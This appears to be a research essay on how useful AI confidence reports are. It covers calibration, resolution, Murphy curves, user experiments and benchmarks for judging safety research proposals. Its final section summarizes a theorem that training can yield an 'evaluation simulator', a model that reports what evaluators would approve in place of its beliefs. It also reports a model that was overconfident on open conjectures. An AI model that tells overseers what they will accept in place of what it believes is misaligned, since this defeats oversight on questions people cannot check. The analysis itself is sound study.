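| Cost of accepting a wrong answer | Accept above | No reports | Sorting reporter | Overconfident sorter |
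|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 75% | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 95% | 100 | 100 | 150 |

When a wrong answer means a loss of 20, the sorting reporter has no value, because even its better group of answers is right only 90% of the time and the user still has to check everything. The overconfident sorter does harm, because the user accepts fifty answers labeled 100% and loses 100 on the five that are wrong.

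The sorting reporter is most valuable, at 37.5, when the loss from a wrong answer is 2.5. The threshold then equals the 60% base rate, so a user without reports would be indifferent between accepting every answer and checking every answer.

A signal's resolution therefore doesn't determine how useful it is to a given user. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence had half the resolution of sampled agreement. After recalibration it seldom rose above 50%, so a user who checks every answer with less than 75% confidence would have checked nearly everything.

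Forecasters sometimes change a forecast because the stakes are high. The website *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event is so serious that deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified. A calibrated probability makes this unnecessary. Using the same forecasts, an airport can prepare for fog when the chance is 10%, while someone with less at stake can wait until it is 60%.

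### Wrong labels and wrong beliefs

Suppose a reporter makes the same two groups as the sorting reporter but labels them 90% and 80%. Only 30% of the second group is right. With a wrong answer costing 4, a trusting user accepts everything and pays 160, which is 60 more than with no reports at all. Resolution is still 0.09. If the user learns that "80%" from this reporter means 30%, the cost drops to 70. (Correcting labels can't help where good and bad answers share one label, which caused most of the users' losses in the Confidence Game.)

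Someone who can make only a fixed number of checks needs the reports to be in the right order, but doesn't need the percentages to be accurate. With fifty checks, that person would go through the "80%" group and catch 35 of the 40 mistakes, even though the label is wrong. Accurate percentages matter to someone who weighs the effort of each check against the risk of a mistake.

Some labeling errors are harmless even to a trusting user. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) describe two forecasters in a place where it rains half the time. The first always says 50%. The second says 100% on 99% of the rainy days and 0% on 99% of the dry ones. On the remaining days it says 49% or 51%, with the two numbers swapped. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but its forecasts are at least as good as the first's for every possible decision.

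Feng and colleagues also say that a forecaster who says 99% whenever it will rain and 1% whenever it won't can be worse for some decisions than one who always says 50%. This appears to be a mistake. Someone who hears 99% either acts as if rain were certain, which is correct, or needs more certainty than that and does what they would have done on hearing 50%. Either way, they do at least as well as they would with the constant forecast. Overly cautious reports can waste information, but only overconfident ones, like the sorter's 100%, can leave a user worse off than the base rate would.

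All these calculations assume that the user knows the base rate. A constant report is uninformative only to such people. Suppose a user believes 90% of the answers are right and would accept everything, for a total loss of 160. If they believe the constant reporter's figure of 60%, they will check everything, and the loss will fall to 100. That saves 60, twice what the sorting reporter saves someone who already knows the base rate.

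Researchers have to choose what to compare a confidence report with. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proves that no proper score that averages over individual forecasts can give the same expected score to every constant forecast, so no single score marks zero skill. The paper suggests requiring a forecaster to beat the best forecast possible without skill. This is a sensible test of whether reports contain information about individual cases, but it gives no credit for correcting a user's mistaken belief about the average.

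People who are told an AI's base rate of correct answers may not use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. After seeing its answers, participants were right 49.8% of the time, and explanations did not help. If the AI's accuracy on these questions was close to 76%, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer.

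### When one reporter is better for every user

When the labels are correct, the sorting reporter is at least as useful as the constant reporter, however serious a mistake would be. DeGroot and Fienberg studied such comparisons in 1982 using the statistical concept of sufficiency. Bröcker explains that one forecaster is sufficient for another if it could imitate the other's forecasts, matching their statistical properties, using only its own forecasts and some randomness.

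For example, suppose a weaker reporter says 80% for fifty answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% for the other fifty, of which 20 are right. The sorting reporter can imitate it by rolling a die for each answer. When it would have said 90%, it says 80%, or 40% if it rolls a six. When it would have said 30%, it says 40%, or 80% if it rolls a six. On average, 45 × 5/6 + 15 × 1/6 = 40 right answers are labeled 80%, as with the weaker reporter.

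In general, write r for the first reporter's report, s for the second's, and y for the outcome. The first is sufficient for the second if there are probabilities Q(s | r), which don't depend on y, such that

P(s, y) = Σ Q(s | r) × P(r, y)

where the sum runs over the first reporter's possible reports. In the example, Q(80% | 90%) is 5/6 and Q(80% | 30%) is 1/6.

A user who has the sorting reporter's numbers can roll the die too, turning them into the weaker reporter's numbers and doing exactly as well as someone who has only those. The user will usually do better by using the original numbers. For instance, when a wrong answer means a loss of 4, the weaker reporter's user loses 90, compared with 70 for the sorting reporter's user.

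Conversely, if every rational user does at least as well with one reporter as with another, then the imitation is possible. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) credits this 1953 theorem to the statistician David Blackwell and gives a third equivalent condition. The probabilities a user should hold after hearing the better reporter must be a mean-preserving spread of those after hearing the other, meaning they have the same average but are more spread out. Here, 90% and 30% are a spread of 80% and 40%, which are a spread of 60%.

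Many pairs of reporters can't be ranked in this way. Reporters A and B from the comparison of scoring rules are both perfectly calibrated on 100 answers, 50 of them right. A assigns 80% to half of the answers and 20% to the rest. B assigns 100% to 15 answers, 0% to another 15, and 50% to the other 70. If accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 2, the user's total loss is 70 with A and 85 with B. If it carries a loss of 4, the totals are 90 with A and 85 with B. Each reporter is better for some users, so neither is sufficient for the other.

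*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* points out that equal resolution doesn't make two reporters interchangeable either. If B were certain about 36 answers, 18 right and 18 wrong, both reporters would have a resolution of 0.09. The user's total loss with B would be 82 at either stake, which is still worse than with A when the loss from a wrong answer is 2, but better when it is 4.

Sufficiency assumes that users know what each label means. The overconfident sorter is sufficient for the constant reporter, but the trusting user lost an extra 50 with it when the penalty for a wrong answer was 20.

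### Murphy curves

A Murphy curve shows how well users with different thresholds would do if they took the reports at face value. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, define its height at a threshold θ as the average of these penalties:

- 2θ for each wrong answer with a report above θ, which the user accepts by mistake.
- 2(1 − θ) for each right answer with a report below θ, which the user checks for nothing.
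- 2θ(1 − θ) for each report exactly equal to θ.

At a threshold of 75%, the sorting reporter's user accepts five wrong answers, with a penalty of 1.5 each, and needlessly checks 15 right ones, with a penalty of 0.5 each. The penalties total 15, or 0.15 per answer. They are proportional to the user's excess cost, which is the cost beyond what the user would incur with perfect knowledge. In the checking example, the excess cost was 70 − 40 = 30, or 0.30 per answer. The curve's height is always 2/L times the excess cost per answer.

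| Threshold | Constant reporter | Sorting reporter | Overconfident sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 35% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Area under the curve | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The area under a Murphy curve is the Brier score, so the Brier score is an average over users that counts every threshold between 0 and 1 equally. The overconfident sorter has a good average even though it does worse than the constant reporter at thresholds above 90%.

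Other proper scores are averages of the same curve with different weights. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which is why it ranked reporter B ahead of reporter A, while the Brier score ranked A ahead of B. Their Murphy curves cross at about 29% and 71%, with A's lower between those thresholds and higher outside them.

If one forecaster's Murphy curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. Feng and colleagues define the informativeness gap as the largest advantage one forecaster offers over another in any decision, once the stakes are put on a common scale. It equals the greatest vertical distance by which the first forecaster's Murphy curve is below the second's. For the sorting and constant reporters, the gap is 0.30, at a threshold of 60%.

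Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting two other curves next to the Murphy curve. A reliability curve plots observed frequencies against reported probabilities, so it shows which reported probabilities are wrong and by how much. An ROC curve plots, for each possible threshold, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under this curve is the AUROC. The ROC curve depends only on the order of the reports, so it shows how well they could work for someone who knew how often answers at each confidence level were right.

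One curve isn't enough to judge the reporter that labels its groups 90% and 80%. Its ROC curve is identical to the sorting reporter's, but its reliability curve shows that the group labeled 80% should be labeled 30%. At a threshold of 75%, its Murphy curve has a height of 0.60, twice the constant reporter's, so a trusting user with that threshold is better off avoiding the reporter until someone corrects its labels.

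Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared four sets of forecasts of whether a solar flare of at least a certain size would occur the next day. The forecasts from the US weather agency NOAA had a lower Murphy curve than those from the Korean Space Weather Agency at every threshold, so they were better for any purpose. Forecasts from Trinity College Dublin had the worst Brier score, 0.193 against 0.184 for the Korean forecasts. But the Dublin probabilities were too high, which recalibration can fix, and the Korean forecasts were the worst at discrimination. A user who could recalibrate might well prefer the Dublin forecasts.

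### Experiments with informative confidence

These calculations describe users who respond to probabilities perfectly. To see what real people do, Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had 110 participants watch animations of colored dots and say which of four colors was the most common. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. After each of the 100 trials they learned which color was correct. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five AIs:

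| AI accuracy | AUROC of AI confidence | Human accuracy before advice | Human accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence had no relation to its accuracy, participants did about as well as if they had always copied its answers. When its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, they did 11 points better, even though the AI was no more accurate. The AI with 55% accuracy also helped people more than the three AIs with 66% accuracy and less informative confidence.

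Li and Steyvers derived a formula for the accuracy an ideal user could reach with an AI's help. For someone who is right 53% of the time alone and can't tell which of their own answers are good, the formula gives 82% with the best of the five AIs, so the participants got most of the available benefit. The formula also shows that the AI's confidence has no value to a person who would only be guessing. That person should always follow the AI, however unsure it is, because their own guess would be no more likely to be right.

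The effect was small at realistic levels of discrimination. Most AUROCs measured for language models' stated confidence are between 0.5 and 0.85. In this experiment, increasing the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 raised final accuracy by only two points, which could easily be chance with about 22 people in each group.

### Whether people can correct the labels

In theory, users can work out that a system is right only 30% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people do this. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw an AI's confidence, judged whether its answer was right, and then got feedback. The AI was right half of the time. Its confidence was roughly accurate, too high, too low, or reversed, with high confidence indicating a wrong answer.

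| AI confidence | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount overconfident reports within 50 trials and ended up doing as well as those with the standard AI. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of that group never got much above chance. In the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

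This supports the view that discrimination matters more than calibration for someone who uses a system repeatedly and finds out whether it was right. However, the conditions were unusually favorable, because feedback was immediate and the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. A user who asks a chatbot a medical question may never find out whether the answer was right, and in that case the confidence labels need to be correct from the start.

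### When better calibration does not change decisions

Improving calibration doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Recalibration lowered the forecasts' ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely. The researchers then adjusted the calibrated numbers using prospect theory, a model of how people misjudge probabilities. If people treat 90% as 80%, the system shows 90% when the calibrated forecast is 80%. With this adjustment, decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely, and a second experiment on loan approvals gave similar results. Participants reported the same level of trust in every version.

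The rain experiment had no right answer about when to cancel, so a closer match between forecasts and decisions doesn't show that people made better decisions. But Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that exaggerated its confidence made people's final answers more accurate. Exaggeration could have this effect if people give good advice too little weight. It would stop helping once they learned to discount it, as participants in the dot experiment did.

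A perfectly calibrated report can also be more useful to some people than to others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied this in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a card game with 703 participants. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw an AI's probability of red and could change the guess.

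Three groups of players had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers controlled which cards the players saw. In one group, the cards were misleading: among piles with the same AI probability, those that looked redder tended to be less red. Players in the other two groups got more reliable impressions. When their first guess was the less likely color, they switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the misled group.

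The AI's numbers were right on average over all the piles, but not among the piles that looked red to a misled player. So the researchers recalibrated the AI separately for different levels of the players' own confidence, a technique called multicalibration. A fourth group, with the same misleading cards, used the recalibrated AI and chose the better color only about two percentage points more often. The method also requires knowing how confident each user is before the AI responds.

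### Confidence displays for language models

The most direct test with a language model found no benefit from showing people uncertainty information. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers written by GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or a color for each word based on its token probability.

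| Display | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 65.7% |
| Score for each word | 64.8% |
| Score for each step | 64.6% |
| Score for the whole answer | 61.7% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but the displays changed behavior. With word-level scores, people agreed with the model more often. With step-level scores, they clicked on a link for 32% of the questions instead of 56%, and did fewer web searches. If checking takes a lot of effort, that might count as a benefit, since accuracy was about the same. However, participants didn't finish significantly faster.

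The study doesn't rule out that informative confidence scores would help. The researchers wanted to reproduce how current methods behave, so they didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores. They suspect that overconfident scores were part of the problem. If the scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, people had little to gain from considering them.

The text around a number can also affect how much people believe an answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling which were right.

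### Effects on the user's own confidence

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments drifts toward the AI's. This worsened calibration for most participants, who were already overconfident.

The same tendency can be useful if the AI is cautious. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. After some practice, they saw predictions from an image classifier with 94% accuracy. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy and had a calibration term of 0.036. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, with a calibration term of 0.005, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

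All three groups then judged new cells without the AI. Only the group that had seen the cautious, badly calibrated probabilities had become better calibrated. Its average calibration term fell by about a third, to 0.041. A well-calibrated system that is right 94% of the time has to report high confidence in most of its answers, which makes it a poor example for novices who are right about 70% of the time. The group that saw the cautious probabilities learned to be less certain in general, but got no better than the other groups at identifying blasts.

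## Confidence on questions whose answers cannot yet be checked

All the scores so far compare reports with outcomes. For some of the questions people most want to ask an AI system, such as whether a proposed safety method will work, nobody knows the outcome yet. An evaluator then knows only the reports p and the share w of cases that got each one. Without o, how often the event happened after each report, the evaluator can't compute the calibration or resolution terms in Murphy's formula, and without the base rate m, they can't compute the uncertainty term.

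Suppose a system gives fifty research proposals a 90% chance of success and another fifty a 30% chance. Its Brier score will be 0.05 if the first fifty all succeed and the rest all fail, and 0.65 if the reverse happens. If the reports are calibrated, the score should be about 0.15, but the evaluator cannot assume calibration because that is what they wanted to test.

An evaluator can identify uninformative reports without outcomes in only one case, when a system gives every proposal the same probability. Such reports have zero resolution whatever happens. Reports that vary could be informative or random, and an evaluator can't tell which from the numbers alone.

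### Carrying a calibration record over to new questions

The usual solution is to test the system on questions with known answers and hope that the results carry over. For calibration, this assumes that for every confidence level c,

P(Y = 1 | C = c, new questions) = P(Y = 1 | C = c, old questions)

This can fail even if the system is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the old questions, the sorting reporter gave 90% to 45 of its 60 right answers and to 5 of its 40 wrong ones. Suppose it sorts right and wrong answers at the same rates on 100 new questions, but only 20 of its answers are right:

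| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among 90% reports | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Right answers among 30% reports | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 75 (7%) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Models may be right less often on open questions than on questions with known answers. Known answers are often ones that someone could look up or find with a quick experiment, so the open questions are probably harder. When ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted open conjectures, its average stated confidence of success was 62%, but it solved 10% of them.

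Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how well such a record applies in other settings. They audited models that choose among options supplied by a program, using short requests that people might make to a digital assistant. For one model, Jev 1.13, they used English requests to set a confidence threshold above which 95% of answers should be right. When they applied the threshold in 51 other locales, accuracy above it reached 95% in only eight.

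Calibration can also carry over to a new setting when discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, does not. Brom and Li cite a study of Indonesian regional languages by Fadli and colleagues, in which Jev's calibration error did not grow but its discrimination worsened.

### Calibration within groups

A calibration record is an average over a set of questions, and it needn't hold in any part of that set. The constant reporter that gives 60% confidence on both history and chemistry questions is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 30 points too low on history and 30 points too high on chemistry.

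In the audit, the multilingual version of the open-weight model Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on 1,000 Portuguese requests after temperature scaling. Its ECE was 0.312 on requests about dates and times, one of the scenarios in the test.

Some of that gap is due to chance, as Brom and Li acknowledge. They included scenarios with as few as 30 requests. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 30 answers evenly over ten confidence levels, its ECE would average about 0.19. The ECE of 0.312 is therefore good reason to look more closely at dates and times, but it probably exaggerates how badly calibrated the model is there.

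A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires confidence reports to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. If the groups are history and chemistry questions, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence must be right in each subject. In practice, evaluators allow a small tolerance and ignore combinations of group and confidence level with very few cases.

Multicalibration forces a system to have some resolution if the groups have different base rates. If reports are calibrated within a group G, their average in that group must equal its base rate, m(G). They are also calibrated overall, so their resolution equals their variance. That variance can't be smaller than the variance of the group averages, and so

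resolution ≥ Σ w(G) × (m(G) − m)²

where w(G) is the group's share of all cases and the groups don't overlap. For history and chemistry, with base rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the minimum is 0.09.

A system that reports the same confidence for every answer fails this test, but one that reports 90% for every history answer and 30% for every chemistry answer can pass it without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within either topic. Passing the test with finer groups requires more informative reports, but each group then has fewer cases to test.

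Multicalibration makes a calibration record more applicable to new sets of questions. Suppose the new questions are 80% chemistry instead of 50%, and the success rates within each topic stay the same. Overall accuracy falls to 42%, so the constant reporter is now 18 points too high, while the system that reports by topic is still calibrated. This protection covers new mixtures of the groups that the evaluator tested, but not new kinds of questions. If nobody has outcomes for any safety method of a certain type, nobody can check calibration within that group.

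### Judging research proposals

Choosing which AI safety research to pursue requires judgments that can't yet be checked, since a project's value may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time.

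The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, the worst matched 41%, and the average was 52%. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the standard error with 92 pairs is about 5 points, and the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would score, on average, about 60%. Better evidence for Fable 5 is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately.

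Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, but a moderately low score is no reason to reverse a model's choices. Reversing them would help if the model reliably preferred the worse proposal, but someone guessing at random on 92 pairs has about a one in six chance of scoring 45% or less.

In TASTE a model states the probability that the first proposal is the better one, and a probability of exactly 50% earns half credit. A model that always said 50% would therefore score 50%, ahead of those seven models. If the order of each pair is random, the first proposal is the better one half of the time, so this model would also be perfectly calibrated. It would be no help at all in choosing a project. (A constant 60% confidence in one's own choice is different, because the choice itself can be informative.)

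Whatever a model scores, the labels are opinions and not outcomes. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a researcher will prefer proposal A, and such reports are calibrated against the labels. Suppose also that researchers pick the truly better proposal 70% of the time, whether or not the model predicted their choice. The probability that A is truly better is then

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

so a report that is calibrated about the researcher is 24 points too high about the research. Nobody knows the true figure to use in place of 70%.

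The labels may also depend on who gave them and how. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and many of their disagreements were about how well a technique would generalize or how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

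*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has many more cases but the same limitation. It contains 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with the reviewers' scores for soundness.

Models do much better when experiments provide the answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments for each of eight open-ended research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts to reach the same score, though the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 13% to 77%. TasteVal and TASTE test different skills, and Opus 5.5 was not among the 19 models in TASTE. Still, a good record on problems like Sherburn's would be a poor reason to trust a model's confidence about which safety project is worth starting.

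### Logical consistency between forecasts

Some confidence reports can be shown to be wrong without knowing any outcomes, because they break the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities that a method will work and that it won't must add up to 100%, and the probability that two methods both work can't exceed the probability that the first one does.

Suppose an AI model gives a 70% chance that a method will work and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. These add up to 120%, and subtracting ten percentage points from each gives 60% and 40%. The sum of the two squared errors then falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the method works, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. Because the error falls in both cases, the correction can be made before the result is known.

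Another check of this kind is to show each pair of proposals in both orders. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order changed models' preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes also tended to match fewer of the researchers' labels, so in this case inconsistency was a sign of poorer judgment.

Consistency checks assume only logic, so passing them proves little. A system that always says 50% passes the test of opposites and is unaffected by the order of a pair. It would fail when exactly one of three options is right, because its probabilities would add up to 150%, but it could fix that by giving each option one third. In general, a system can pass every consistency check by treating all basic claims as independent coin tosses and calculating its other probabilities from those. A base-rate reporter therefore passes if it applies its base rates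 consistently.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another substitute is to ask the same question many times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that the answer is right. This assumes that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones, which is often true enough to be useful. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence.

However, those researchers used known answers to turn agreement into probabilities. Without known answers, nobody knows how likely an answer is to be correct when a model gives it nine times out of ten. A model that has learned a popular but mistaken view about a safety method may give the same wrong verdict every time.

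A base-rate reporter can pass this consistency check too. If the evaluator asks for the confidence report several times, a constant report is perfectly consistent. If the evaluator uses the model's most common answer as the answer key, the reporter only has to state how often the model's answers match that key on average. Suppose 85% of a model's answers match its most common answer to the question, but only 60% are right. Always reporting 85% is then calibrated against the substitute key but 25 points above the model's actual accuracy.

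### Borrowing calibration from another model

In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a weaker model, the reference, to correct a stronger but miscalibrated one. They assume that the reference is calibrated.

In one example, the strong model gives half of the investments a 10% chance of doubling and the other half a 70% chance. The reference gives every investment a 50% chance. If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments will double, but the strong model's reports average 40%, so the two can't both be calibrated.

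The method replaces the strong model's reports with the nearest ones that could be true if the reference is calibrated. With the Brier score, that means adding ten points to both groups, for reports of 20% and 80%. To see what this gains, write r for the old report and Y for the outcome. The average improvement is

average of (r − Y)² − (r + 0.1 − Y)² = 0.2 × (m − 0.4) − 0.01

where m is the true base rate. If m is 0.5, the Brier score improves by 0.01, however the successes are divided between the two groups.

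Two models are mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated at once. Kong and colleagues prove that when models report full probabilities, a correction that cannot worsen the expected score is possible exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. The proof covers every outcome pattern in which the reference model is calibrated.

The reference in this example always reports the base rate, which is enough because the method only requires the reference to be calibrated. A strong model that always reported the correct base rate would be mutually calibrated with any calibrated reference, so the method would leave its reports unchanged. The correction also can't add resolution, because each new report depends only on the strong model's old one. If the 10% group actually does better than the 70% group, the method will still give the 10% group the lower number.

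The correction relies on an assumption about the reference that may be wrong. In the example, the correction makes the Brier score worse if the true base rate is below 45%. Kong and colleagues also prove a version for an imperfect reference, which guarantees an improvement only if the gain exceeds a penalty for the reference's calibration error.

The test covered three families of models with 8 billion parameters and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The reference was the base version of each model, before it was trained to follow instructions, because base versions are often better calibrated. The correction lowered expected calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks without using the correct answers. But the evidence that base models are often better calibrated comes from questions with known answers. Applying the method to research proposals would mean assuming that base models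 are better calibrated there too, which cannot yet be checked.

### An impossibility result for training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on behavior alone cannot guarantee that a model that is honest when people can check its answers will also be honest about everything else.

One example in the literature is a model trained to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. Two different models would get a perfect score on them. One reports what it believes about the code. The other, called an evaluation simulator, predicts what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and no such code appears in training.

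Their theorem makes four assumptions about the training:

- It rewards the model for matching the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training cases.
- The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training cases.
- The training method has no preference among models that perform optimally on the training cases.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. A companion theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes during training follow a pattern that the model can learn. In that case, every model that performs optimally in all situations is an evaluation simulator, provided the task meets some technical conditions.

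The framework also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that an honest answer is a single best guess. Friedl and colleagues explicitly exclude probability reports, so the theorem doesn't directly cover confidence reports, but the argument seems to extend to them. Suppose a developer trains a model with the Brier score on questions where the evaluators are always right. A model that reports the probability that its answer is true and one that reports the probability that evaluators will approve it get the same score. If both are later asked whether a safety method will work, and the method looks convincing but probably won't, the first might report 30% and the second 85%.

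The result is weaker than its title may suggest, because it shows that such training can produce a dishonest model but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Real training methods may favor one of the two models, perhaps because it is simpler, and the theorem doesn't apply to a method that reliably favors the honest one. It also doesn't rule out methods that use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a source of feedback during training. However, a probe for belief would have to work on the uncheckable questions too, and researchers can validate it only on cases where they can independently determine what the model believes.

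Evaluators may also become able to check answers that they cannot check now. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must exist, but nobody could confirm it until Johann Galle observed Neptune through a telescope in 1846. Evaluators who record a model's confidence on open questions today can score it as the answers arrive. The easiest questions will probably be settled first, so those scores may be a poor guide to how reliable the model's confidence is on the questions still open.
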